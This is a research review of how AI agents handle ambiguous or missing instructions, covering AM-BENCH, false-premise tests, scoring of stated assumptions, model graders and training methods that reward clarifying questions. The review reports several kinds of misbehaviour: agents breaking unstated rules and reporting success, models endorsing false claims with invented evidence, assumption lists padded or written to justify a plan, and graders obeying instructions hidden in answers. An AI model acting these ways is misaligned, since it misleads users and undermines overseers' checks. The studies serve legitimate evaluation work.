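In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (October 2026) examined how different kinds of ambiguous or missing information affect an agent's work. They adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, three times on each version, for 20,160 runs in total.

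They scored separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it followed the rules of the complete version. An agent succeeded only if it did both. The table shows percentages averaged over all 20 combinations of model and harness.

| Version | Finished | Kept the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
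| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

An agent without a goal usually fails to finish, which tells the user that something is wrong, while an agent without the rules breaks them and still finishes as often as an agent that has them. The zero in the last row is partly due to the design, because each task includes tools that break the rules, and the scoring applies the rules even when the agent wasn't given them. But a company that never wrote down its policy of archiving customer data would have the same problem, because its agent could delete the records, finish the job and report success.

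The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. These gains imply that agents asked questions in about 30% of the runs without a goal and about 5% of the runs without constraints. The estimate is generous because it assumes any question would recover all the missing information.

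The choice of harness affected how often agents asked questions more than the choice of model did. Agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. No harness was best for every model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on incomplete tasks by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The two GPT models were the best on complete tasks and the worst on incomplete ones, and crediting them for their questions did not change that order. A developer therefore can't choose a model for incomplete requests from its scores on complete ones, or assume that a result from one harness holds in another.

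Huang and colleagues also measured how often an agent succeeded in every run. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in at least one of three runs on 39.9% of the incomplete tasks but in all three on only 11.0%. HiL-Bench and LHAW count a task as solved if any of three attempts works. That is a reasonable measure of what a model can do, but success in all three runs should matter more to a company, because it has only one set of customer records.

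### Questions with false premises

Users can also state things that are wrong. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether models challenge false claims in a user's question. They collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and put each claim into five requests. These presuppose the claim more and more strongly, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports it with citations.

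The researchers compared models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning switched on and with it switched off or set to a low level. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. For the strongest requests, the range was 37% to 70%. Part of that rise may be because a model asked to write a supporting article can follow the instruction without accepting the claim, though the article misleads the reader either way.

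Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before agreeing with the user. Claude's runs in HiL-Bench showed the same pattern of noticing a problem and carrying on. About 12% of the 240 responses contained invented evidence, and almost all of these were written for the two strongest kinds of request.

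These models date from 2025 and were answering questions, not taking actions. An agent can often check a claim, as the earlier agents in Zhao and colleagues' study seem to have done when a user wrongly told them that a folder was empty. An agent should also check a claim that the backup is fine, even if the manager is confident.

### What planted gaps leave out

The checks that make a test task valid also exclude some of the most dangerous assumptions, the ones that are nearly always right but disastrous when wrong. Suppose a developer writes 100 versions of the records example for HiL-Bench, and the backup is broken in only one. An agent that deletes the records without asking passes the other 99. HiL-Bench's limit for passing without help is 5%, so the developer would have to discard the task. HiL-Bench therefore covers gaps where a guess is nearly always wrong. An agent could become very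 good at noticing those gaps and still act on the dangerous assumptions that the checks exclude.

The number of gaps is also artificial. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three, and the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available to help. An agent at work doesn't know how many of its requests have serious gaps, so a high score on HiL-Bench doesn't show that an agent would ask questions at a sensible rate there.

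Simulated users also answer more reliably than real people do. The one in HiL-Bench has the exact answer to every blocker and gives it immediately. A real manager might not know the answer, might misunderstand the question, or might be away until after the release. Some agents in the simulated shop went ahead after an answer that did not settle their doubt, and a test in which every answer is perfect can't detect that fault. It also can't show whether an agent picks the right person to ask, since there is only one person to ask.

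A relevant question also doesn't prove that the agent knew why the answer mattered. In the test with the missing date, an agent that asks for the cutoff gets full credit even if it just tends to ask about dates and didn't realise that this one determines which customers it will delete. The developer could check by adding a version in which every customer has ordered within the past week. No reasonable cutoff would then change what the agent should delete, so an agent that understood the purpose of the date would look at the orders and not ask.

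Ask-F1 gives credit only for questions. An agent that states its assumption and takes a step the user can undo gets no credit, even when that is better than asking.

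## Judging a stated list of assumptions

A developer who wants to give an agent credit for stating its assumptions has to score the list itself. A useful list includes the assumptions that matter, in a form people can check, and is short enough that they will check it.

### Scoring what a list covers

In an invented example, a task involves five assumptions, A to E. Resolving them is worth 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 respectively, and for simplicity, resolving several is worth the sum of their values. A, B and C count as critical. The combined score in the table is calculated like Ask-F1, but for items on a list instead of questions.

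| Assumptions listed | Precision | Recall | Combined score | Share of value | Value minus 0.5 per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 67% | 0.80 | 90% | 8.0 |
| B and C | 100% | 67% | 0.80 | 40% | 3.0 |
| A, B and C | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 8.5 |
| All five | 60% | 100% | 0.75 | 100% | 7.5 |

The combined score rewards an agent for naming critical assumptions and leaving out the rest, but it counts every critical assumption equally, so it gives the same 0.8 to a list that covers 90% of the value and one that covers 40%. The share of value gives more credit for the assumptions that matter most, but it ignores the length of the list. An agent that names all five critical assumptions would get full marks even if it also listed 500 others.

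The last column counts the reader's time as 0.5 per item. At that rate, C is worth listing, but D and E are not. If the reader's time counted for more than 1 per item, the agent should leave out C too.

To use either value score, a developer has to work out the values for each test task. When the values can't simply be added together, as with the two backup copies, the developer should value the whole list at once. Both scores also assume that somebody acts on the list. If readers correct only half of the false assumptions they read, listing A and B is worth 4.5 instead of 9.

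### Scoring the agent's confidence

The agent can also give a probability that reversing each assumption would change its action. A developer then checks each one with the edit-and-rerun test and records 1 if the agent's usual action changes and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities and the results:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the stated probability for assumption i, and yᵢ is the result. A lower score is better. Suppose the records agent says there is a 90% chance it would act differently if the backup were broken and a 10% chance if the release were at five. If only the broken backup changes its action, each stated probability is off by 0.1 and the score is 0.01. An agent that gave 90% for both would score 0.41.

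Exaggeration raises the expected score. If reversing an assumption of some kind changes the action with probability p, an agent that states q can expect to score:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent can't affect the p(1 − p) part by changing its statement, and the rest is zero only when q equals p. If p is 30%, an honest agent expects a score of 0.21 and one that states 90% expects 0.57. This depends on squaring the gap between q and the result. If the score were the unsquared gap, the honest agent would expect 0.42 but could lower that to 0.30 by stating 0%.

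Models may need this discouragement. Harsha and colleagues (2023) found that models reported an average of 94% confidence in their explanations regardless of quality, according to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). Those models are old, but an agent with the same habit would expect to score 0.62 in the example above.

An agent that chooses which assumptions to list can get a good Brier score by listing trivial ones and giving each a 0% chance of changing the action. To prevent this, the developer can fix the list in advance and treat any assumption the agent omits as if the agent had stated 0%. An omitted assumption that does change the action then gets the worst possible score, 1.

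An agent can get a perfect Brier score and still act badly. If it deletes the records whether or not the backup works, and correctly states a 0% chance of changing its decision, it gets the perfect score of 0. The developer needs the value score to see that the backup should have affected the decision.

### How a list can mislead

The simplest way to spoil a list is to pad it with items that would not affect the decision, such as the font of the report. A manager who skims 30 items may miss the one about the backup. A grader can detect padding by deleting items and checking whether the list still covers the same value.

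Obvious assumptions are harder to catch. "The customer database contains customer records" would change the agent's action if it were false, so it passes the edit-and-rerun test. An agent also improves its Brier score by giving it a 99% probability. But it is almost certainly true, so resolving it is worth almost nothing. Such items tend to appear on the lists for many different tasks, and readers never correct them.

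An agent can also word an assumption so loosely that nobody can check it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) discusses an account in which broadening a claim and hedging it have the same effect, because both make the claim true in more possible worlds. "The data is adequately protected," for example, could be true in almost any company. An agent should word the assumption so that a reader can name a result that would refute it, as in "Last night's backup contains every record due for deletion and can be restored," which could easily turn out to be false.

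The most serious fault is omitting an assumption that mattered, and a reviewer may not be able to spot the omission from the list alone. The reviewer can start from the agent's planned actions. For every step that is hard to undo, the list should include at least one assumption that, if false, would make the step a mistake. If the agent plans a deletion but lists only assumptions about the report's format and the release time, it has left out the assumptions behind the deletion. Developers can also test for omissions by changing facts that the agent didn't list and seeing whether its action changes.

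Finally, an agent may choose first and then write a list that justifies the choice. Every item then supports the plan, and the agent takes the same action in fresh runs where any one item is reversed. Drafting a plan before listing assumptions can help a model find the ones its decision depends on, but it becomes a fault when the agent would go ahead whatever the reader replied.

### Using a model as the grader

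Developers who score thousands of lists will usually use a language model to grade them, and the model's biases can distort the scores. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether model graders prefer longer answers that are no better. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama graders favoured padded versions by 0.24 to 0.44 on the study's scale, while a Claude grader slightly disfavoured them (−0.12). The same graders could also recognise completeness, since they nearly always chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete.

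A rubric, a set of criteria written in advance, seems to remove much of graders' preference for longer answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model graders marked answers against a rubric. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, because they met more of the criteria. But three sets of answers averaging about 230 characters scored 0.875, and three averaging about 520 scored 0.868.

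For a list of assumptions, the rubric would include the ones that matter. Like the share of value, a grader that followed this rubric would neither reward nor penalize padding, so the developer would still have to add a penalty for each extra item.

Length can bias human judges too. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that essay length swayed Llama 3.1 70B less than it swayed human raters, though the study also found a case of the opposite.

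Studies disagree on whether model graders penalize caveats. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most graders marked down answers containing expressions of uncertainty, whether or not the answers were correct. That would be a serious bias against an agent that admits it hasn't tested the backup. *JudgeProfile* (2026) instead found weak positive links between caveats and graders' preferences. The strength of the link was 0.146 for qualifying a claim and 0.043 for hedging, compared with 0.149 for assertiveness. The 2024 study is better evidence of cause because it varied the expressions of uncertainty without changing whether the answer was correct, while the 2026 study shows only which qualities go with preferred answers. A developer can check a particular grader for this bias by giving it the same list in confident and cautious wording.

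Model graders agree with people fairly well when the criteria are specific. In *LexRubric* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B gave the same verdict as legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) found that two model graders agreed with two human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, concludes that writing a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to bring automatic grades closer to human ones. It also warns that model graders can follow instructions hidden in the answers they grade.

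Agreement among model graders is less reassuring where the rubric is incomplete. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 model graders with human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the rules left room for interpretation, the models converged on the reading that most examiners preferred and missed the minority reading. If an agent names a real danger that the rubric's author overlooked, a panel of models might agree that the item is irrelevant. A person should therefore review items that match nothing in the rubric before the grader counts them as padding.

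None of these studies graded lists of assumptions, so developers should compare any grader with human judgements on their own tasks.

### Whether readers catch more errors

Users miss many assumptions when an agent doesn't list them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state.

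The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Another 12 people used this interface for four finished tasks and the ordinary record of the agent's steps for four others. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | With assumptions listed |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
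| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The study's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the list only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. They also found errors faster with the list, but they were more confident in the wrong answers they approved. One participant explained approving an answer partly by saying that "the assumptions make sense to me as well."

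This study is the closest available test of a stated list, but it can't isolate the effect of the assumptions because the researchers added highlighted evidence and a checklist of requirements at the same time. They also wrote the assumptions by hand. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick, which may account for some of the misplaced confidence. With only 12 people, the study could also have missed a modest improvement.

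Having readers identify the assumptions themselves might work better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave 214 people an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to pick or write an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Others had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, some did both exercises, and the rest only clicked to continue.

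The people who identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often. The difference was statistically significant compared with the what-if exercise but not compared with no exercise. But a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks associated the assumptions exercise with less than half the odds of accurate feedback. That analysis also reverses which tasks people found hard, so its outcome may have been coded backwards. Until somebody resolves the conflict, the study gives only weak support for the exercise.

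Readers' opinions are a poor guide to what helps them. Participants rated the what-if exercise as more helpful, although those who did it accepted flawed work most often. Data analysts in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) liked being able to edit the AI's stated assumptions. That is a reason to offer the feature, but it doesn't show that they corrected the assumptions that were wrong.

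People who review a whole plan can miss its flaws or make it worse by editing it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, and the assistant's plans for three of the tasks were flawed. Most people trusted whatever plan they saw, so their trust matched the plan's quality in 75% to 97% of cases when the plan was sound but only 3% to 27% when it was flawed, depending on the task and how much control they had. People who could edit the plans slightly improved one of the flawed ones, but on average they made another flawed plan and all three sound ones worse.

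Someone who reads a plan at the start can't catch an assumption that the agent makes later. In one task, a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The success rate was 3% to 6% when the agent carried out the plan automatically and 22% to 23% when people could check and correct each step.

People also miss errors in finished work when nothing draws attention to them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people reviewed a coding agent's programs, some of which contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants failed to fix the hidden defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a defect made the checks fail, people readily found it.

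People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Seeing a visible failure may have briefly made them more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group is small, and different tasks appeared in different positions.

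These results suggest that a list should give readers something to test. A manager can easily accept "The backup works" without checking it. The manager would know what to check and why if the agent wrote, "I have not tested last night's backup, and nobody can recover these records if it is incomplete." The agent should put that item first and show it just before the deletion. No one has yet tested whether such wording would make people catch more errors.

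### Questions and interruptions in deployed agents

A stated assumption is useful only if somebody reads it in time. A study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), gives some idea of how often people are watching. It found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes and that 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the work.

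Anthropic measured how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it stops. Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to stepping in when they see a problem. They may never see an assumption that appears only in a request for approval.

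People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, Claude had presumably relied on an assumption that the user knew was false. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that Claude responds to difficulty, but it doesn't show whether Claude asks the right questions.

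*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about agents. In 4.2% of them, the agent acted on something consequential without asking, and in 1.2% it asked unnecessarily. In another 11.5%, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, so an accurate list of assumptions at the start doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. These percentages don't measure how often the failures happen, since people choose what to post. In a separate survey of 73 experienced users, the kinds of failure they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

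Developers could collect more direct evidence by recording how often users correct a stated assumption. A low rate could mean that the assumptions are true, too obvious to be worth stating, or unread. Developers could test whether users read them by including a false assumption in a practice task and seeing whether users object before the agent acts on it.

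## Training agents to ask about what changes the outcome

When researchers trained a model on HiL-Bench, they knew which questions to reward because they had planted every gap themselves. Ordinary tasks don't come with a list of gaps. In 2026, several groups tried instead to reward questions for the effects of their answers, such as making the correct result more likely, changing the agent's next action or improving the task's outcome.

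### Prompting and imitation

The easiest approach is to tell a model to ask clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous, for example because the table covers two years and the user doesn't say which one they mean. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. A prompt that made the model ask before every answer cut its score from 0.31 to 0.18. A prompt that let the model choose when to ask raised the score to 0.48, but the model asked about 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

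Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions. Its score rose to 0.58, but it asked no questions during the test.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) found similar problems in shopping conversations, where a customer might ask about "that jacket" when several are on display. Without training, the same model asked a question in 52% of conversations that needed none, and asked nothing in 74% of those that needed one. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else.

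Dividing the work between agents can help without any training. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a coding system in which one agent detects missing information and another writes the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system completed 69.4% of a set of underspecified programming tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. But *CONTRA* (2026), which tested newer models including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, found that both this approach and direct prompting often missed necessary questions. Its own method collects a broad set of possible questions, then filters them. With a limit of five questions per task, this method achieved the best balance of precision and recall among the methods compared.

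### Earlier training methods

In 2018, Rao and Daumé used a neural network to rank clarifying questions by their estimated value of perfect information. According to Li and colleagues, such work addressed what to ask and assumed that something else would decide when to ask.

STaR-GATE (2024) had a model practise asking questions, then trained it on the conversations that made a good final response more likely. This credits every question in a successful conversation equally, including any useless ones. ACT (2025) trained a model on pairs of replies to the same message, one asking a question and one answering, so that it learned to prefer whichever suited the situation. The pairs teach the model whether to ask, but they don't measure how much a particular question helped.

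### Rewarding questions about the most useful information

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first estimated which kinds of missing information do the most harm. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 real reports of software problems three times each, leaving out some of six kinds of information, such as error messages or a description of the expected behaviour. A coding agent that couldn't ask questions then attempted 700 of the rewritten reports. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% with the full reports.

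The researchers divided this effect among the six kinds of information using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over every possible order of the contributors. In the records example with two backup copies, learning about copy A is worth 1.5 if it comes first and 0.54 if it comes after learning about copy B, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.02. Copy B has the same Shapley value, and the two add up to 2.04, the value of learning about both.

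Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a model to predict success from the kinds of information present, then calculated how much each kind affected its predictions. Error information had the largest effect (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), but this ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers averaged the absolute sizes of the effects, so the scores don't show whether a kind of information raised or lowered the predicted chance of success.

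The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often each kind of information is missing from naturally vague reports. Its table lists error information at 65% and expected behaviour at 33%, but its text swaps them. This matters because the researchers argue that what people most often leave out is not what agents most need. If the table is right, error information is both what people most often leave out and what agents most need, so the argument loses its main example.

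A question about an important fact doesn't help if the user can't answer it. Someone reporting a problem can usually paste an error message but probably doesn't know the order in which a program's internal components run. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the full report but not in the shortened one.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI, which writes all its questions before a separate agent starts the repair. They used reinforcement learning with a reward that is the average of four scores:

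- the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer
- the share that are neither repetitive nor generic
- the share that the user could answer
- the average importance of the kinds of information requested, based on the Shapley values

If a set of questions does too badly on an earlier score, it gets no reward. The researchers did not reward successful repairs directly because each training step would have required complete runs of the coding agent.

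They tested CLARITI on 250 shortened reports from different software projects.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No questions, full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so the main result is that it did about as well with 41% fewer questions. Both recovered roughly 70–75% of the success lost by shortening the reports. CLARITI asked about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. It asked about implementation details less often than GPT-5 did, although these came second in the ranking.

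When the researchers removed the score for importance, success fell to 32.0%. Removing the score for answerability lowered it to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. The reason for this larger drop is unclear, since the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. Those percentages also imply that most of CLARITI's questions asked for information that even the full report didn't contain.

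### Rewarding replies that make the correct answer likelier

CLARITI's reward depends on the kind of information a question requests. CIGAsk, the system that Li and colleagues built, measures the effect of each reply. During training, the researchers know the correct final answer. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of that answer twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply deleted. The question then earns:

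reward = 0.3 × ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the logarithm is ln 4, or 1.39 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). After weighting, the reward is 0.42. The researchers limit the logarithm to between −0.5 and 2, so one reply can add at most 0.6 or subtract at most 0.15.

If a model never asks questions during training, this reward can't teach it to ask. The researchers therefore added a bonus that depends on whether the request is labeled ambiguous in the data.

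| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also earns a score for its final answer. In one example, a user asks for an operating loss carryforward, a tax item that the table lists for two years. CIGAsk asks which period the user means. After the user answers 2019, it gives the right figure, 73,260. A prompted model asks for "more context". The user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total of 131,028.

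CIGAsk scored 0.795 on PACIFIC. It asked on 87.3% of the ambiguous requests and 26.0% of the clear ones. Since clear requests are about five times as common, roughly 60% of the requests it asked about were clear. A different model, Gemma-2-9B, scored slightly lower (0.774) after the same training, but it asked on only 3.1% of the clear requests and 81.3% of the ambiguous ones. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

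The ambiguity bonus made the model ask more often, and the reward for useful replies raised its score after asking. Without the bonus, the model asked on only 17% of ambiguous requests. Without the reward for useful replies, it still asked on 76% of them, but its average score after asking fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Freezing the model that does the scoring also helped. When the model in training scored its own questions, it asked on only 23% of ambiguous requests, and its overall score fell to 0.61.

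Somebody has to label the requests before training, and not every ambiguous request needs a question. Another weakness is that the reward depends on the ratio between two probabilities. A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.004 earns the same 0.42, even though the model will almost certainly still be wrong.

The reward also doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the frozen model in the records example gives deleting a 99% probability of being right and can't predict which format the manager wants. Learning the format doubles the probability of the right choice, which earns 0.21. Asking about the backup earns 0.003 if the backup works and the maximum of 0.6 in the one case in a hundred where it is broken, for an average of about 0.009. The question about the format therefore earns about 23 times as much, although knowing about the backup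 is worth eight times as much to the company.

### Comparing asking with proceeding

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. The agent could learn something about the user by asking which airline they prefer, but the answer wouldn't help it choose. Asking when the user needs to arrive could settle the choice.

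Their system, CLEAT, measures this difference by running the task both ways:

1. It stops a simulated task at a point where the agent could ask a question, and keeps the user's hidden goal fixed.
2. It runs the rest of the task several times with the agent proceeding as it normally would, which may include asking questions later.
3. It runs the rest several times with the agent first asking a particular question and getting a reply.
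4. It subtracts the average outcome of proceeding from the average outcome of asking.

If the average outcome is 0.80 after asking and 0.55 after proceeding without asking, the question is worth 0.25. If the agent also averages 0.80 without asking, the question is worth nothing, even if the runs with the question went well. If a task penalizes questions, the outcomes already include the penalty.

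The comparison trains two models. A small predictor learns to estimate the question's value, 0.25 in this example, from the question and the conversation so far. The agent learns from the individual runs. If a run that began with the question scores 1.0, the agent's reward is 1.0 − 0.55 = 0.45, and if another scores 0.6, the reward is 0.05. The agent therefore also learns to use the reply well. After training, the predictor scores each question on a menu, and the agent asks the one with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. This repeats until no question qualifies.

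Because CLEAT runs each task to the end, it can also credit questions that are useful only together. For example, asking whether a backup exists can get credit if the agent later asks whether it has permission to restore it.

### Why a question's value changes during training

The value of asking, as CLEAT measures it, depends on the agent and its stage of training. If an agent ignores the reply about the backup, asking has no value, even though the right decision depends on the answer. Asking becomes more valuable as the agent learns to act on replies.

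Training can also make a question less valuable. Suppose the agent learns to test the backup itself, so that its average outcome rises from 0.55 to 0.85 when it proceeds without asking and from 0.80 to 0.90 when it asks. The agent does better either way, but asking now adds only 0.05, down from 0.25.

Huang and colleagues therefore keep measuring as the agent improves. When they stopped updating the predictor after the first stage, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in all six settings they tested. An outdated predictor could also keep the agent from trying a question that had since become useful. To guard against this, CLEAT usually tests two questions at each point, one chosen using the predictor and one chosen without it.

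### How well CLEAT works

With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings, which included travel planning, customer service and requests with false premises. In travel planning it scored 63.7% and the next best method scored 50.5%, but in telecom support its lead was less than a point, smaller than the variation between runs.

Huang and colleagues also tried using information gain to decide which questions the agent should practise. This did worse than CLEAT's own measure in all six settings. In airline and telecom support, it scored 3.3 and 2.0 points lower than no guidance. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

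On requests with missing information, the trained agent still resolved every missing point in only 35% of tasks, though it gave the right answer 48% of the time.

CLEAT chooses from a fixed list of topics and turns them into questions in fixed ways, so it can't learn to ask about a backup unless backups are on the list. It also needs to restart a task from the same point many times, which is possible in a simulation but rarely in live use.

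Rare disasters are harder to train for. With the payoffs in the records example and a penalty of 0.3 per question, asking about the backup scores 0.3 lower than proceeding in 99 tasks out of 100. In the remaining task, the backup is broken and asking scores 203.7 higher. Asking is better by 1.74 on average, but there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 tasks contains no broken backup. An agent trained on such a sample would learn not to ask. Developers would need to include extra tasks with broken backups and then correct for their increased frequency.

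### Rewarding replies that change the next action

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent when a reply changes what it does next. This is meant to fix a problem with a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, the agent learns nothing from the comparison, even if one attempt included an excellent question. Early in training, all the attempts at a task got the same score 31–42% of the time on two benchmarks and 76–81% of the time on a third.

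InfoPO rewards a question according to how much the reply raised the probability of the action the agent took next, compared with a reply of "No information found." This requires neither a correct answer for the frozen model to score nor a label for ambiguity. When attempts at a task have different outcomes, InfoPO gives less weight to this reward and more to the outcome.

Like the edit-and-rerun test, this reward detects any change in behaviour, including a change for the worse. An agent that switches from archiving to deleting after a misleading reply could earn as much as one that switches the other way after an accurate reply. When Kong and colleagues removed the outcome from the reward, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.319 across their tests, slightly below the 0.326 it scored before training. With both parts of the reward, it averaged 0.481.

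InfoPO also improved on the untrained model in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues used, though CLEAT scored higher in every one.

### Replaying decisions to look something up

An agent can often find the answer without asking anyone. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching, reading passages and verifying claims. To evaluate a decision, their system returns to the point just before it, restores the state of the tools, and tries both the agent's original choice and an alternative. The same agent finishes the task each time, and the difference between the final scores is the credit for the decision.

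Replaying every decision would cost too much. The system therefore predicts the credit for all of them, replays a random selection, and corrects the prediction for each decision it replays:

credit = prediction + (observed difference − prediction) / probability of replay

Suppose the predicted credit is 0.1, a replay would always show a difference of 1, and the system replays the decision with probability 0.25. The credit is 0.1 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.7 with a replay and 0.1 without one, which averages to 1. The method gives the right credit on average, but the credit for any single decision is noisy.

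On two sets of questions that require several linked facts, the trained agents got both the answer and all the supporting evidence right in 56.7% and 36.8% of cases. These scores were 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points higher than those of a method that had the same access to replays but did not make this correction. A developer could use the same approach to teach the records agent when to read the backup log, by comparing runs where it reads the log before deleting with runs where it deletes without reading it.

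### When imitation is enough

Khebour and Krishnaswamy used a simpler reward in their shopping conversations. The agent gets 1 for identifying the right item, loses 1 for naming the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question, with a limit of three questions. A right answer scores 2 more than a wrong one, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. If two jackets are equally likely to be the right one, the agent averages 0 by guessing and gets 0.9 by asking one question that tells them apart.

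At each turn, BACE has a frozen model write both a question and an answer, and a separate component, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses between them. BACE earned an average reward of 0.940, but the frozen model alone earned 0.938. That model had only learned to imitate an ideal questioner, a program that knew the right item and chose the questions that best narrowed down the options. Two standard reinforcement learning methods lowered the frozen model's reward to 0.926 and 0.918. BACE's advantage over imitation was clearest in the 48 conversations that needed three or more questions or that no questions could resolve. In 56% of these, it identified the right item after the same number of questions as the ideal questioner, compared with 48% for imitation.

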